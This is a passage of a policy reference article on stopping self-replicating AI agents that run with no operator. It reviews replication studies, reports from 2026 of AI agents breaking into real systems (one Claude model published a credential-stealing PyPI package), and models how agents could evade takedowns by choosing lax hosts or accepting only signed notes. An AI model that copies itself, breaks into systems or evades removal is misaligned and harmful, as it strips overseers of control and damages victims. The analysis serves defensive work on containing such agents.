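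Even a huge fleet of household devices would have little computing power. Kimwolf, an existing botnet made up mostly of off-brand TV boxes, infected more than two million devices. A fleet of that size could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model, but together they would match only about 40 H100s, the data-centre chips that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 years of an agent's work, even at the fastest setup speed. That is the total labour, and each finished copy could start work on another device, so the fleet could reach that size in far less time.

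An agent might also improve as it spreads. In one of Anthropic's tests, copies inherited notes from earlier attempts, and their success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to as high as 84% in later ones, without any retraining of the model. Bailey notes that changing the model's underlying behaviour, as some malware does to avoid detection, would probably require retraining, which Anthropic did not attempt.

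### Tests on more powerful machines

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a May 2026 study by the AI safety group Palisade, reports that Qwen3.6-27B copied itself across four virtual machines on three continents, getting into each through a different weakness. At 27 billion parameters, the model is fairly small and falls within the size range that Zhou and Freeman say cannot yet complete the process reliably. The results can both be right, because one successful chain does not show reliability, and the machines must have been much more powerful than TV boxes to run the whole model.

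Larger models improved quickly on the same kind of test. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* says that the rate of completing the test from start to finish rose from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's leading models within 12 months, and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, concludes that soon no one may be able to shut down a rogue AI. But in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, offensive security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compares many of the test environments to "soft jelly" and expects weaker results in a company with even moderate monitoring.

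Software built around a small model can make up for some of the model's weaknesses. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a self-spreading program that uses open-weight models small enough to run on a single graphics chip. The program needs no advance information about a network's layout or its machines' vulnerabilities. The researchers found that giving the model the right information at each step helped a surprising amount. Tests of a model by itself may therefore underestimate what someone could build with it.

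Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had earlier shown AI systems copying their weights and supporting software and working around errors. That was easier than continuing to run on the open internet, where an agent would also have to find new machines and keep control of them.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has examined these skills separately. In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues built 86 tasks to measure self-replication and concluded that the five leading models they tested were not yet a credible threat. AISI reports that the models consistently did well at obtaining computing power, for example through a cloud provider's website, but struggled to copy themselves onto it and keep their access. Keeping access is the skill that matters most in a takedown. These results are more than a year old, so they are weak evidence about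 the newest models.

In AISI's newest test of breaking into networks, published on 1 December 2026, two OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra, took over a well-protected simulated company network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and cost $168 a run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than the testers intended. The British government's cybersecurity agency warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

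The test shows that the strongest models are far beyond what a TV box can run, though it did not involve replication. GPT-6.2 Astra processed 73.1 million tokens in a typical run. The cluster of 15 boxes would need almost six years to generate that many. Much of the total was probably text the model read, which is faster than generating text, but an agent on household devices would still be far slower and would have to use a weaker model.

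The gap between company models and open-weight ones has narrowed. In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Zhipu AI's newest model, GLM-5.3, could build complete attacks on its own. In their tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu AI, but the US government's AI testing centre also rated GLM-5.3 highly for cyber skills. An agent built on a downloaded copy would not need Zhipu AI's permission to keep running.

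### The incidents of 2026, and who could stop the agents

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI could have switched the agent off. The Australian government had no way to do so and did not learn of the intrusion until 10 September, twelve weeks later.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July had escaped from a test environment, and OpenAI could have stopped them by shutting down the test. OpenAI noticed nothing suspicious until 19 July, six days after the attack ended. Hugging Face could defend its own systems but had no control over the agents.

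OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, says that this review uncovered the three break-ins by Claude models, the earliest in April. The supposedly closed test environments were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), so the models had not escaped. Anthropic could have stopped the models at any time, but took about three months to discover the first break-in.

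In one of these incidents, a Claude model published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. A security company installed the package to scan it, and the code stole credentials that Claude then used to get further into the company's systems. Virtualization Review (2026) reports that PyPI's automatic checks removed the package. This was a small takedown by a private organisation, with no court order or request to another state. It prevented new downloads but could not undo the break-in.

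On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one test. AISI could stop them because it was running the test, and it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, according to its *Incident Report*.

The criminal agent that Symantec found hijacking exposed AI services was harder to switch off. Its operators could presumably stop it. The owner of a hijacked service could close that service, and a company whose access keys the agent had stolen could cancel them. But no single owner could stop the whole system, because the agent kept searching for more keys.

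McKerchar sees the laboratory incidents mainly as containment failures, which ordinary security measures can prevent. That seems right for agents running on a company's own machines. But for days or months, some victims were as exposed as if no one could stop the agents, because the people who could did not know they needed to.

### Where the model runs

The best target for a takedown depends on where the agent gets its model. Some agents send each question to a model on a company's servers and act on the answer. The agent's own program can be tiny and run almost anywhere, but it cannot reason without those answers. If it depends entirely on one company, that company can switch it off, so it is not strictly an agent without an operator.

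An agent that carries its own weights does not need any company's permission to run its model, but it does need suitable hardware. The strongest open-weight models require a lot of it. GLM-5.2, for example, takes up more than a terabyte. An agent built on a model of that size would need data-centre chips, which belong to companies that can disconnect them and often bill someone for their use. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that Anthropic's experiments did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres.

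A smaller model could eventually run on household devices. It would be slower and less capable, but millions of people own these devices, and few would notice a TV box doing extra work. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, told Scripps News that manufacturers build such devices cheaply and often provide no way to fix a flaw, so the owner has to throw the device away.

An agent could also combine these arrangements, using ordinary code to spread across household devices and consulting a company's model only when it encountered something unfamiliar. If the company cut off access, the agent would lose much of its ability to adapt, but the ordinary code could keep spreading as a conventional worm.

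### What each takedown tool acts on

| Tool | What it acts on | Does an agent without an operator have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest | People who run the system | No |
| Pressure on affiliates | Criminals' trust in a supplier | No, unless it does business with people |
| Seizing control servers | Machines that send instructions | Only if copies depend on a central server |
| Blocking domains | Names that machines look up | Only if copies need a fixed name |
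| Sinkholing | Traffic to a controller or other copies | Only if copies have to communicate |
| Remote disinfection | Software on each machine | Yes, but defenders need a way in |
| Freezing money | Bank accounts and cryptocurrency | Only if it pays for something |
| Cutting off rented computing | Accounts with hosting and cloud companies | Often if it needs data-centre chips, rarely on household devices |
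| Cutting off a company's model | Accounts and access keys | Only if it calls a company's model |

Even if an agent has no operator, police might look for whoever released it, because that person could know how the copies find one another or whether the code contains a delete command. The copies would keep running during the search. If the release was an accident, there might be no criminal intent and therefore no basis for an arrest.

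Pressure on affiliates worked against LockBit because they had to trust it with their money and identities. Copies of an agent don't depend on that trust, so losing it would not give them a reason to leave the network. An agent could still depend on a few people, such as sellers of stolen accounts or people who rent servers for it, and police could prosecute them or threaten to. This would make it harder for the agent to obtain new machines but would not affect copies already running on hacked devices.

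Freezing an agent's money is more likely to work if the agent rents its computers. A payment company or cryptocurrency exchange can freeze funds that pass through it, and a hosting company is unlikely to serve a customer who stops paying. Cryptocurrency in a wallet that only the agent controls is harder to freeze until the agent tries to spend it. Copies on hacked household devices need no money, because the owners pay for the electricity and internet connection.

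Seizing control servers is still the best technical option when an agent has them. The setup in Anthropic's eight-device test would be a good target because one large model directed everything. Bailey's version of an AI botnet might be almost as easy to disrupt if all its devices took instructions from a few machines. Seizure would fail if every copy had a model good enough to carry on without directions.

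Blocking domains could help if copies of the agent download their model weights from a public website, because defenders could redirect the infected machines' requests. The site could also remove the file. But many people keep copies of popular open-weight models, and an agent could fetch the file from another infected machine instead. Blocking the whole website would hurt many legitimate users for little benefit.

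Sinkholing works better the more an agent's copies depend on one another. CrowdStrike isolated Sality's machines by replacing the peers they contacted, but that would achieve little against an agent whose copies could work alone. A model split across 15 devices is much more vulnerable, because each device handles part of every answer. Blocking the traffic between them would stop the model until the agent found replacement devices. Few homes contain 15 TV boxes, so the parts would probably have to communicate over the internet, where providers could see and block the traffic.

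Copies pass notes to their successors. If the successors don't check where these notes came from, defenders might also be able to plant false ones that cause the successors to fail or stop. An agent could prevent this by accepting only signed notes, just as many botnets accept only signed instructions. None of the published experiments tested planting false notes, so this option is speculative.

Remote disinfection is the only tool on the list that targets something every agent must have, a running copy on a machine. The difficulty is reaching that copy. PlugX had a built-in delete command, and every copy contacted the same address. A developer could build a similar command into its agents, but an agent that can change its own code might remove it. Defenders could instead enter a device through the weakness the agent had used, unless the agent had closed it. They would also have to fix that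 weakness, or another copy could reinfect the device the next day.

A cloud company can cut off an agent's rented computing within minutes of finding the right account, but the agent might have accounts under several names or with hosts that ignore complaints. The 2025 AISI tests suggest that models may be quite good at opening new accounts. Data-centre chips give defenders an advantage because they are expensive, and an owner is more likely to notice a hijacked rack of them than a hijacked home router. If the agent has broken into a data centre, the data centre's owner is also a victim and will usually want to remove the agent, even in a country whose government refuses to help.

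Cutting off an agent's access to a company's model is probably the fastest takedown tool. OpenAI or Anthropic can refuse the agent's requests whatever country the rest of it is running in. But the company has to recognise those requests among millions of others, which may be difficult if the agent spreads them across many stolen API keys. A well-designed agent could also switch to another company's model, so the companies would have to share what they know about it.

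None of this affects a downloaded open-weight model. Canal says nobody has found a robust way to build in safeguards that would prevent such a model from acting as a worm. EquiStamp and FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, found that almost any removal method available online works on the existing safeguards. A developer could stop distributing the weights after an incident but could not recall the copies people already had.

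If an agent carries its own weights and runs on household devices, internet providers and device owners would have to do most of the remaining work. Anthropic suggests that providers notify customers whose devices are infected and limit them to a short list of safe websites, presumably until they have dealt with the infection. According to Engadget, providers used this method very effectively against the Mirai botnet. Providers can do this without access to the device or proof of a crime, but a false alarm could cut a household off from most of the internet.

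Better passwords and security updates would leave fewer devices that an agent could break into. Britain already bans easily guessed default passwords on connected devices. But such rules, like quarantine by internet providers, protect only homes in countries that adopt and enforce them.

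## Is cooperation fast and wide enough? A calculation

An agent without an operator may survive in countries that do little to remove it, depending on how fast it copies itself and how long each copy lasts. The simple model below, made for this reference, illustrates how these factors trade off. Its starting numbers are assumptions, not measurements of a real agent.

### The model

Suppose each running copy makes r new copies a day. A copy that runs for T days before someone removes it makes r × T new copies on average. If r is 1/7, or one new copy a week, a copy removed after two days makes an average of 2/7 of a new copy, so most such copies make none. A copy removed after 180 days makes about 26 on average.

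Now suppose that a share p of new copies lands in uncooperative jurisdictions and survives T_u days on average, while the rest survive T_c days. The average survival time of a new copy is then p × T_u + (1 − p) × T_c. Multiplying by r gives R, the average number of successors per copy:

R = r × [p × T_u + (1 − p) × T_c]

If R is below 1, the copies do not replace themselves and the population shrinks. *Sensitivity analysis of a branching process evolving on a network* (2015) gives the standard result that a population whose members reproduce and die independently can last only if R is above 1, and is otherwise certain to die out eventually. Anthropic's warning about household devices depends on the same condition. The Korea Times reports that a slow network could keep growing if each compromised device infected enough others.

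This example assumes that each copy makes one new copy a week on average (r = 1/7 per day), and that copies survive an average of 2 days in cooperative jurisdictions (T_c) and 180 days in uncooperative ones (T_u). If 5% of new copies land in uncooperative jurisdictions, the average copy survives 9 + 1.9 = 10.9 days, so R is about 1.56 and the agent spreads. At 2%, the average is 3.6 + 1.96 = 5.56 days, so R is about 0.79 and the agent dies out. The threshold is p ≈ 2.8%, where the average copy survives exactly seven days. To stop this agent, more than 97% of new copies must land in places where someone removes them after two days on average.

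The few copies in uncooperative jurisdictions do most of the reproducing. At p = 5% they produce about 1.29 of the 1.56 successors.

If every state cooperates, p = 0 and R is T_c divided by 7, so the agent still spreads if those states take more than seven days. If nobody ever removes the copies in uncooperative jurisdictions, T_u has no upper limit, and the takedown fails for any p above zero, however quickly cooperating states act.

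### A failed takedown can still slow the agent

R gives the direction of change but not its speed. We can calculate the speed if we assume that defenders are as likely to remove an old copy as a new one. Without removal, a population of agents that each copy themselves weekly doubles in about five days. With removal and p at 5%, it doubles in about five and a half months. With p at 1%, it doubles about once a year, even if copies in uncooperative jurisdictions last forever. So a takedown that fails this test could still prevent most of the harm for a long time.

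Even successful takedown efforts shrink the population slowly. At p = 2%, it halves only about every 14 months because the remaining copies are mostly the long-lived ones, so an agent that is dying out could still cause trouble for years.

Chance matters most at the start. At p = 5%, a single copy placed at random has only about a 3% chance of founding a lasting population, since it probably lands where someone soon removes it. With a hundred such copies, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%. Removing copies quickly is therefore much more valuable in the first days, but only if defenders already know what to look for.

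### Trading speed for inclusion

The table shows the largest share of new copies that can land in uncooperative jurisdictions before the agent starts to spread, again assuming one new copy a week.

| Survival in cooperating states | T_u = 40 days | T_u = 90 days | T_u = 180 days | T_u = 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (instant removal) | 17.5% | 7.8% | 3.9% | 1.9% |
| 2 days | 13.2% | 5.7% | 2.8% | 1.4% |
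| 5 days | 5.7% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| 7 days or more | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Cutting T_c from five days to two more than doubles the share that defenders can tolerate, to 2.8%. Instant removal would raise it only to 3.9%, while halving survival time in uncooperative jurisdictions would raise it to 5.7%. Once cooperating states act within a couple of days, they would therefore gain more from shortening survival at the slowest hosts than from acting faster themselves.

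The result is similar for a much faster program. Code Red, a worm released in July 2001, infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) simulated what it would have taken to contain it. Each infected machine tried ten random internet addresses a second and found a new victim about every 20 minutes. Blocking infected machines one by one worked only if defenders blocked each within 20 minutes, which is the model's condition for p = 0. Defenders had up to two hours to deploy a filter that recognised the worm's traffic, because a single update blocked every copy.

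The simulation also tested partial participation. When three quarters of networks filtered their own customers' traffic, the worm still reached over a quarter of the vulnerable machines within a day. Filtering by just the 40 best-connected internet providers kept it below 5%, because most traffic passed through them. But against a worm ten times as aggressive, even the top 100 providers could not keep infections below 18%, however fast they reacted. The worm spread through the roughly 1% of routes between vulnerable machines that those providers did not cover. The internet has changed a great deal since 2001, but the result is a useful warning that which networks take part matters more than how many.

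### How long malicious hosts stay online

*Developing Security Reputation Metrics for Hosting Providers* (2016) describes hosting companies ranging from those that remove malicious content within hours to bulletproof hosts. The model simplifies this range into two groups.

The best public figures come from URLhaus, a project that collects web addresses distributing malware and reports them to the hosts. In autumn 2018, sites went offline an average of 3 days and 2.5 hours after a complaint, according to Help Net Security's *Most hosting providers take too long to remove malware distribution sites*. The project's operator, abuse.ch (2018), had notified more than 600 hosting companies in two months, and only 16% of them reacted within six hours on average. By January 2019, the average time sites stayed active had risen to 8 days and 10 hours (abuse.ch, 2019).

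This difference reverses the model's result. If every state cooperates (p = 0), the agent dies out when T_c is 3.1 days (R = 0.44) but spreads when T_c is 8.4 days (R = 1.2). The earlier average covered only about two months of measurements, so it probably missed many of the slowest removals.

The 2019 figures also show how poorly a host's country predicts its speed:

| Network | Country | Average reaction time |
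|---|---|---|
| Critical Case | Italy | 22 hours |
| Chinanet Jiangsu | China | 3.5 days |
| DigitalOcean | United States | 6.5 days |
| RTComm | Russia | 10 days |
| ColoCrossing | United States | 16 days |
| Alibaba | China | 32 days |
| Chinanet backbone | China | 40 days |
| China Unicom | China | 53 days |

The three slowest networks were Chinese, but another Chinese network was faster than DigitalOcean, and the Russian network was faster than ColoCrossing. Domain registrars vary similarly. According to SIDN's *Anti-abuse activities do work*, 40% of registrars remove phishing and malware within 24 hours, while 25% take more than seven days. Most of the slow ones are in Asia, but Alibaba's Chinese registrar was among the most secure and its Singapore registrar was among the least secure.

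A host can also be uncooperative even when the state it operates in cooperates. *Tickets to Hide* (Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2026) studied internal records that investigators seized from a Dutch hosting company, covering nine years and 1.3 million complaints. The company told its customers about only 11.1% of the complaints concerning botnet control servers and floods of traffic, and telling a customer does not mean that anything was removed. It reacted much more often when its own business was at risk. After Spamhaus, which lists sources of spam, blocked all of the company's addresses, the company complained to the customer responsible that thousands of people could no longer send email. The company was raided in 2020 but was still operating in 2025.

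In the model, p should therefore be the share of copies on machines where nobody will act in time, not the share of countries outside a treaty. One Dutch company's records cannot show how common such hosts are, but they suggest that network operators can shorten T_u by threatening to disconnect a host, even without help from the host's government.

A T_u of 180 days is plausible. *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024) found that malicious PDF files stayed online for about five months on average, and about six on one type of cloud storage. Many were on ordinary hosting services, so criminals' files can evidently last for months even without a hostile government, if nobody notices or bothers to remove them.

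These figures mostly concern web pages and files, which a host can delete more easily than it can clean a whole server. None of them covers AI agents, and most are years old. URLhaus also measures time from the complaint, whereas the model measures survival from when the copy starts, so the URLhaus figures leave out the time it takes to notice a problem. Australia, for example, took twelve weeks to learn that an OpenAI agent had entered its Medicare portal. If defenders need five days to notice a copy and two to remove it, T_c is seven days, which is too slow even if every host cooperates.

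The outcome is probably worse for household devices, because owners have to do much of the cleaning. After Code Red, most machines took 16 days to get the security fix, and thousands still lacked it after six weeks. If T_c is 16, R is about 2.3 even when p is zero. Only ten states carried out the PlugX clean-up, so it seems unlikely that 97% of infected homes would be in places that act within two days.

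### How fast an agent might copy itself

Code Red's r was about 72 a day at first. An AI agent that carries its own model would spread far more slowly. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies of a replicator on household devices to double in days, which roughly matches r = 1/7 with no removal. Their estimated setup times put an upper limit on r. If each copy spent all its time setting up the 9-billion-parameter model elsewhere, and always succeeded, cooperating states would have to remove copies within about one to two days to keep R below 1. For the 26-billion-parameter model, they would have about three to six days.

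Failed attempts lower r. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of attempts, so each new copy would take about three tries. But success rates in AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. One copy a week is a reasonable middle guess for an agent that does not yet exist, and the true value could easily be several times higher or lower.

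### One copy's survival and the months of preparation

German investigators needed 29 months to prepare for the Emotet takedown, and European police had supported work on Sality for nine years before the action against it. Those were the times needed to understand a whole network and organise a strike. They do not measure T_c, which is how long a single copy lasts once defenders can recognise copies and have a routine for removing them.

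A delay in building that routine still gives the copies time to multiply. Without removal, one copy that reproduces weekly becomes more than 70 in a month and about 380,000 in three months, if it finds enough suitable machines. Removal can still shrink the population after that, but there will be far more copies to remove, many of them in places where they will last.

Formal requests are too slow for routine takedowns. If police needed a mutual legal assistance request for every copy, and each took the 6 to 24 months found in 2014, cooperating states would be at least as slow as the model's uncooperative ones, and R would be at least 26. A T_c of two days is realistic only if hosts, internet providers and local police act under their own country's rules, without waiting for a foreign request about each machine.

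### Objections to the model

**Suitable hardware is limited**, which helps defenders. As copies fill the suitable machines, more attempts reach a machine that already has one, and growth slows. If attempts are random and p is 5%, the agent persists, but its population levels off at about 3% of suitable machines. Copies then occupy about 43% of the suitable machines in uncooperative jurisdictions and less than 1% of those elsewhere.

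Weak hardware also makes each copy fragile. The TV boxes in Anthropic's test had only 1 to 4 gigabytes of memory each, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, and the larger model needed all 15 boxes. If each box lasted 60 days on average and losing any one stopped the model, a copy would last about four days. An agent that could quickly replace lost boxes would avoid most of this problem.

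**Large models are slow to copy.** This also helps defenders, because it lowers r. With one new copy every 30 days instead of every seven, and the other numbers unchanged, the tolerable share in uncooperative jurisdictions rises from 2.8% to almost 16%. Large transfers are also easier to notice than small ones, which shortens T_c. Jamieson O'Reilly, the security specialist who criticised Palisade's test environments, says in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* that sending 100 gigabytes through a company network for each new victim would be very noticeable.

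**Defenders can also remove copies in one simultaneous strike instead of steadily.** This helps a lot if the copies share something they need, as Emotet's did, because one action can then stop copies everywhere. It helps much less if each copy can work alone. In the growing population with p at 5%, about 73% of running copies are in uncooperative jurisdictions, because copies there last longest. A perfect strike everywhere else removes only the other 27%, and the survivors replace them within about two weeks. If nobody has been removing copies beforehand, a strike can remove 95%, but without follow-up the population returns to its old size in three weeks.

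Human operators recover quickly too. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) studied websites that sell attacks flooding other sites with traffic. After police seized many of them on one day, many operators promptly tried to return, and some already owned spare domain names. The median time from registering a new domain to being back online was eight hours.

**An agent may choose its hosts.** This raises p and helps the agent, perhaps more than anything else on this list. If half of all new copies went to uncooperative jurisdictions, R would be 13. Criminals already spread their infrastructure across borders. *Marked for Disruption* (2021) found download servers for the malware Dridex in up to 35 countries, and reported that the operators of another program, Dorkbot, probably kept servers in reserve. Low prices can have a similar effect even when an agent isn't trying to avoid the police. *Study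 on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) found that heavily abused hosting companies often sold very cheap servers, and that offshore resellers claimed to use some of those companies' infrastructure.

Copies of an agent might accumulate on hosts that ignore complaints even if the agent doesn't know which hosts those are. Copies on such hosts leave far more successors, so if successors inherit notes about where to find machines, the notes that lead to safe hosts will spread. Infecting neighbouring machines would also keep copies in uncooperative networks. Code Red II, a later worm, preferred addresses close to its current host. With T_u at 180 days, the population in uncooperative networks can sustain itself, whatever happens elsewhere, if copies there place at least about 4% of their successors in similar networks.

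**Interruptions in cooperation help the agent.** *Noise can lead to exponential epidemic spreading despite $R_0$ below one* (2021) shows that a population can grow when its removal rate fluctuates, even though the average R is below 1. If a political dispute or a court ruling stopped all removals for a month, the number of copies could grow more than seventyfold, which could undo a lot of earlier work.

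**States that refuse requests may still remove a system that harms them.** That would lower T_u and help defenders. If copies lasted 40 days there, about as long as malware sites on the Chinanet backbone in 2019, the threshold would rise from 2.8% to about 13%. A state that ignores foreign police but cleans its own networks within six weeks therefore hinders a takedown much less than its treaty record would lead one to expect. But a state would have little reason to look for an agent that quietly used computing power and caused no other trouble.

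## Emergency channels and plans outside criminal law

The calculation assumed that each copy would be removed within about two days, which is too little time for a criminal case. Emergency teams, hosting companies and diplomats can pass on a warning within minutes, whether or not anyone intended the harm, but hardly any of them can compel anyone in another country to act on it.

### Emergency teams, hosting firms and hotlines

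In November 1988 a graduate student released the Morris worm, which spread much faster than he seems to have intended and disrupted a large part of the early internet. The US government responded by setting up the first computer emergency team. Another worm in 1989 exposed how badly separate teams worked together, and in 1990 several of them founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). It now has hundreds of member teams in about a hundred countries, including China's national team.

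If a team in country A sees an agent's traffic coming from country C, it can send C's team the addresses and a description of the program within the hour. C's team can then warn the owners and their internet providers. C's law determines what the team can order them to do. The American cybersecurity agency can tell civilian federal agencies to disconnect a system, but it can mostly only advise private companies. Since 2021, Germany's equivalent has been able to order large internet providers to redirect traffic, or to send infected devices a command that removes a named malicious program. In December 2024 it had providers redirect the traffic of up to 30,000 infected devices, such as digital picture frames, without needing a suspect.

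Cooperation between technicians can also break down for political reasons. FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

A hosting firm can suspend a customer under its own contract, and a network operator can block an address, as many did against Emotet. A foreign investigator can only ask them to act. Hosts in the EU have a good reason to respond, because a host that knows about illegal content and does not act quickly can lose its protection from liability. What counts as illegal is less clear when an agent rents a server and pays its bills.

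Governments have also set up hotlines for computer incidents. The United States and Russia agreed on one in 2013, and the Americans used it in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in their election. But a hotline is useful only if someone answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the US shot down a Chinese balloon.

| Channel | What it can order | What it can only ask |
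|---|---|---|
| National emergency team | Depends on national law, and often nothing | Foreign teams and most companies to warn owners or remove copies |
| FIRST | Nothing, beyond its own membership rules | Members to share information and help one another |
| Request to a host or network operator | Nothing | The firm to suspend a customer or block traffic |
| Diplomatic hotline | Nothing | The other government to use its own powers |

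### The US-China incident channel

On 25 September 2026, at the end of a state visit by Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. China's State Council confirmed the agreement a day later in nearly the same words but kept the term AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

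Agents without an operator seem to be among the risks the two governments had in mind. The Arabic news site Arab48 reported that, before the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had discussed a formal way to communicate about risks that included uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. But the announcement did not define an incident. It also left out the channel's format, the institutions that would run it and the procedure for responding, as Fakti.bg's *US, China set up AI incident hotline* (2026) points out.

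Officials have since added few details. On 10 November Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents, and said he also expected them to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later it was still not public who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

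Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough. Bessent afterwards stressed a different result, an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). None of these accounts gives a contact point or an alert threshold for the channel, or reports that it has been used. The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

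The threshold for using a US-China AI incident channel will matter a great deal. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo suggests that a likely trigger is an autonomous agent getting into websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that was quietly copying itself would meet Triolo's threshold early, while there were few copies to remove, but might not meet Chan's until there were far too many.

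Triolo also says that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. In the Medicare case, a hotline would not have warned Australia much sooner if OpenAI had not yet noticed or reported the intrusion.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that current relations allow. That is plausible because Washington tightened its chip restrictions in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. Still, an alert channel requires much less trust than sharing technology or accepting common rules.

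### Other arrangements between governments

The EU links its members' computer emergency teams, and a separate network of officials manages large cyber incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The G7's voluntary 2023 code of conduct for AI developers also includes incident reporting. The international network of national AI institutes mainly compares methods for testing models, and China is not a member. None of these arrangements empowers a state to have a system in another country shut down.

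In 2015, UN member states endorsed a set of norms for behaviour online, one of which comes closer to what A needs. Under it, a state should respond to appropriate requests to reduce malicious activity coming from its territory and aimed at another state's critical infrastructure. A state can make such a request without identifying a suspect, and since 2024 a UN directory has listed diplomatic and technical contacts for these requests. But the norm is voluntary, and it would not clearly cover an agent that had not yet harmed critical infrastructure.

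China's national emergency plan, revised in early 2025, covers AI safety along with dangers such as epidemics and cyberattacks. The government therefore has a domestic framework for acting on an alert, though it might not use it to help a rival.

### Rehearsing the crisis

RAND, an American policy research organisation, has published some of the most detailed work on what governments would do next. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no shared account of which AI capabilities could lead to a loss of control, no agreement on the best warning signs, and no clear thresholds for declaring an emergency. They also found that detection relied on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. They recommend mandatory reporting, protection for whistleblowers,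 tracking of computing resources and regular exercises. OpenAI's late discovery of the Hugging Face intrusion supports their concern about detection.

Another RAND team tested how a government might make decisions under pressure. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise, starting in spring 2025. Participants played a US president's senior national security advisers. In the first turn, they learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the next turn, set a week later, intelligence confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading worldwide and had begun to take over factories.

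Participants' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw an act of war that called for a forceful response, including steps to forestall Chinese action around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue agent was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. They thought it would be very hard to mobilise against China while working closely with it, so a wrong guess in the first days could rule out the cooperation they would need later.

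Participants thought some measures were worth taking regardless of who was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. But they doubted that the government could shut down the right machines, because they did not know which were vulnerable and private companies controlled many of them. In every run, they said it would help to set up a back channel to China about rogue AI before a crisis. In one run, they added that the agents had probably compromised ordinary communications, so governments would need a secure alternative.

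These findings are useful but fairly weak evidence of what a real government would do. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former officials, and 11 of those took part in the same run. Most of the others were analysts. The scenario also withheld the attacker's identity and asked participants how to respond to the uncertainty, so attribution was likely to come out as a central problem. The exercise settled attribution within a week, but a real investigation could take much longer. Even in one week, an agent that copies itself weekly would multiply about 2.7 times if nobody removed copies.

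### Why the drastic options are unreliable

If ordinary removal fails, a government might consider far more destructive measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that the United States might be able to take alone, quickly and with worldwide effect. The paper assumes an AI that threatens catastrophe and has already spread across the world or soon will.

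One measure is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics. Vermeer estimates that a single explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Ordinary buildings provide some shielding, and a windowless one with metal siding cuts the field tenfold. Data centres might survive while power grids failed. The explosions would also look like a first strike to other nuclear states.

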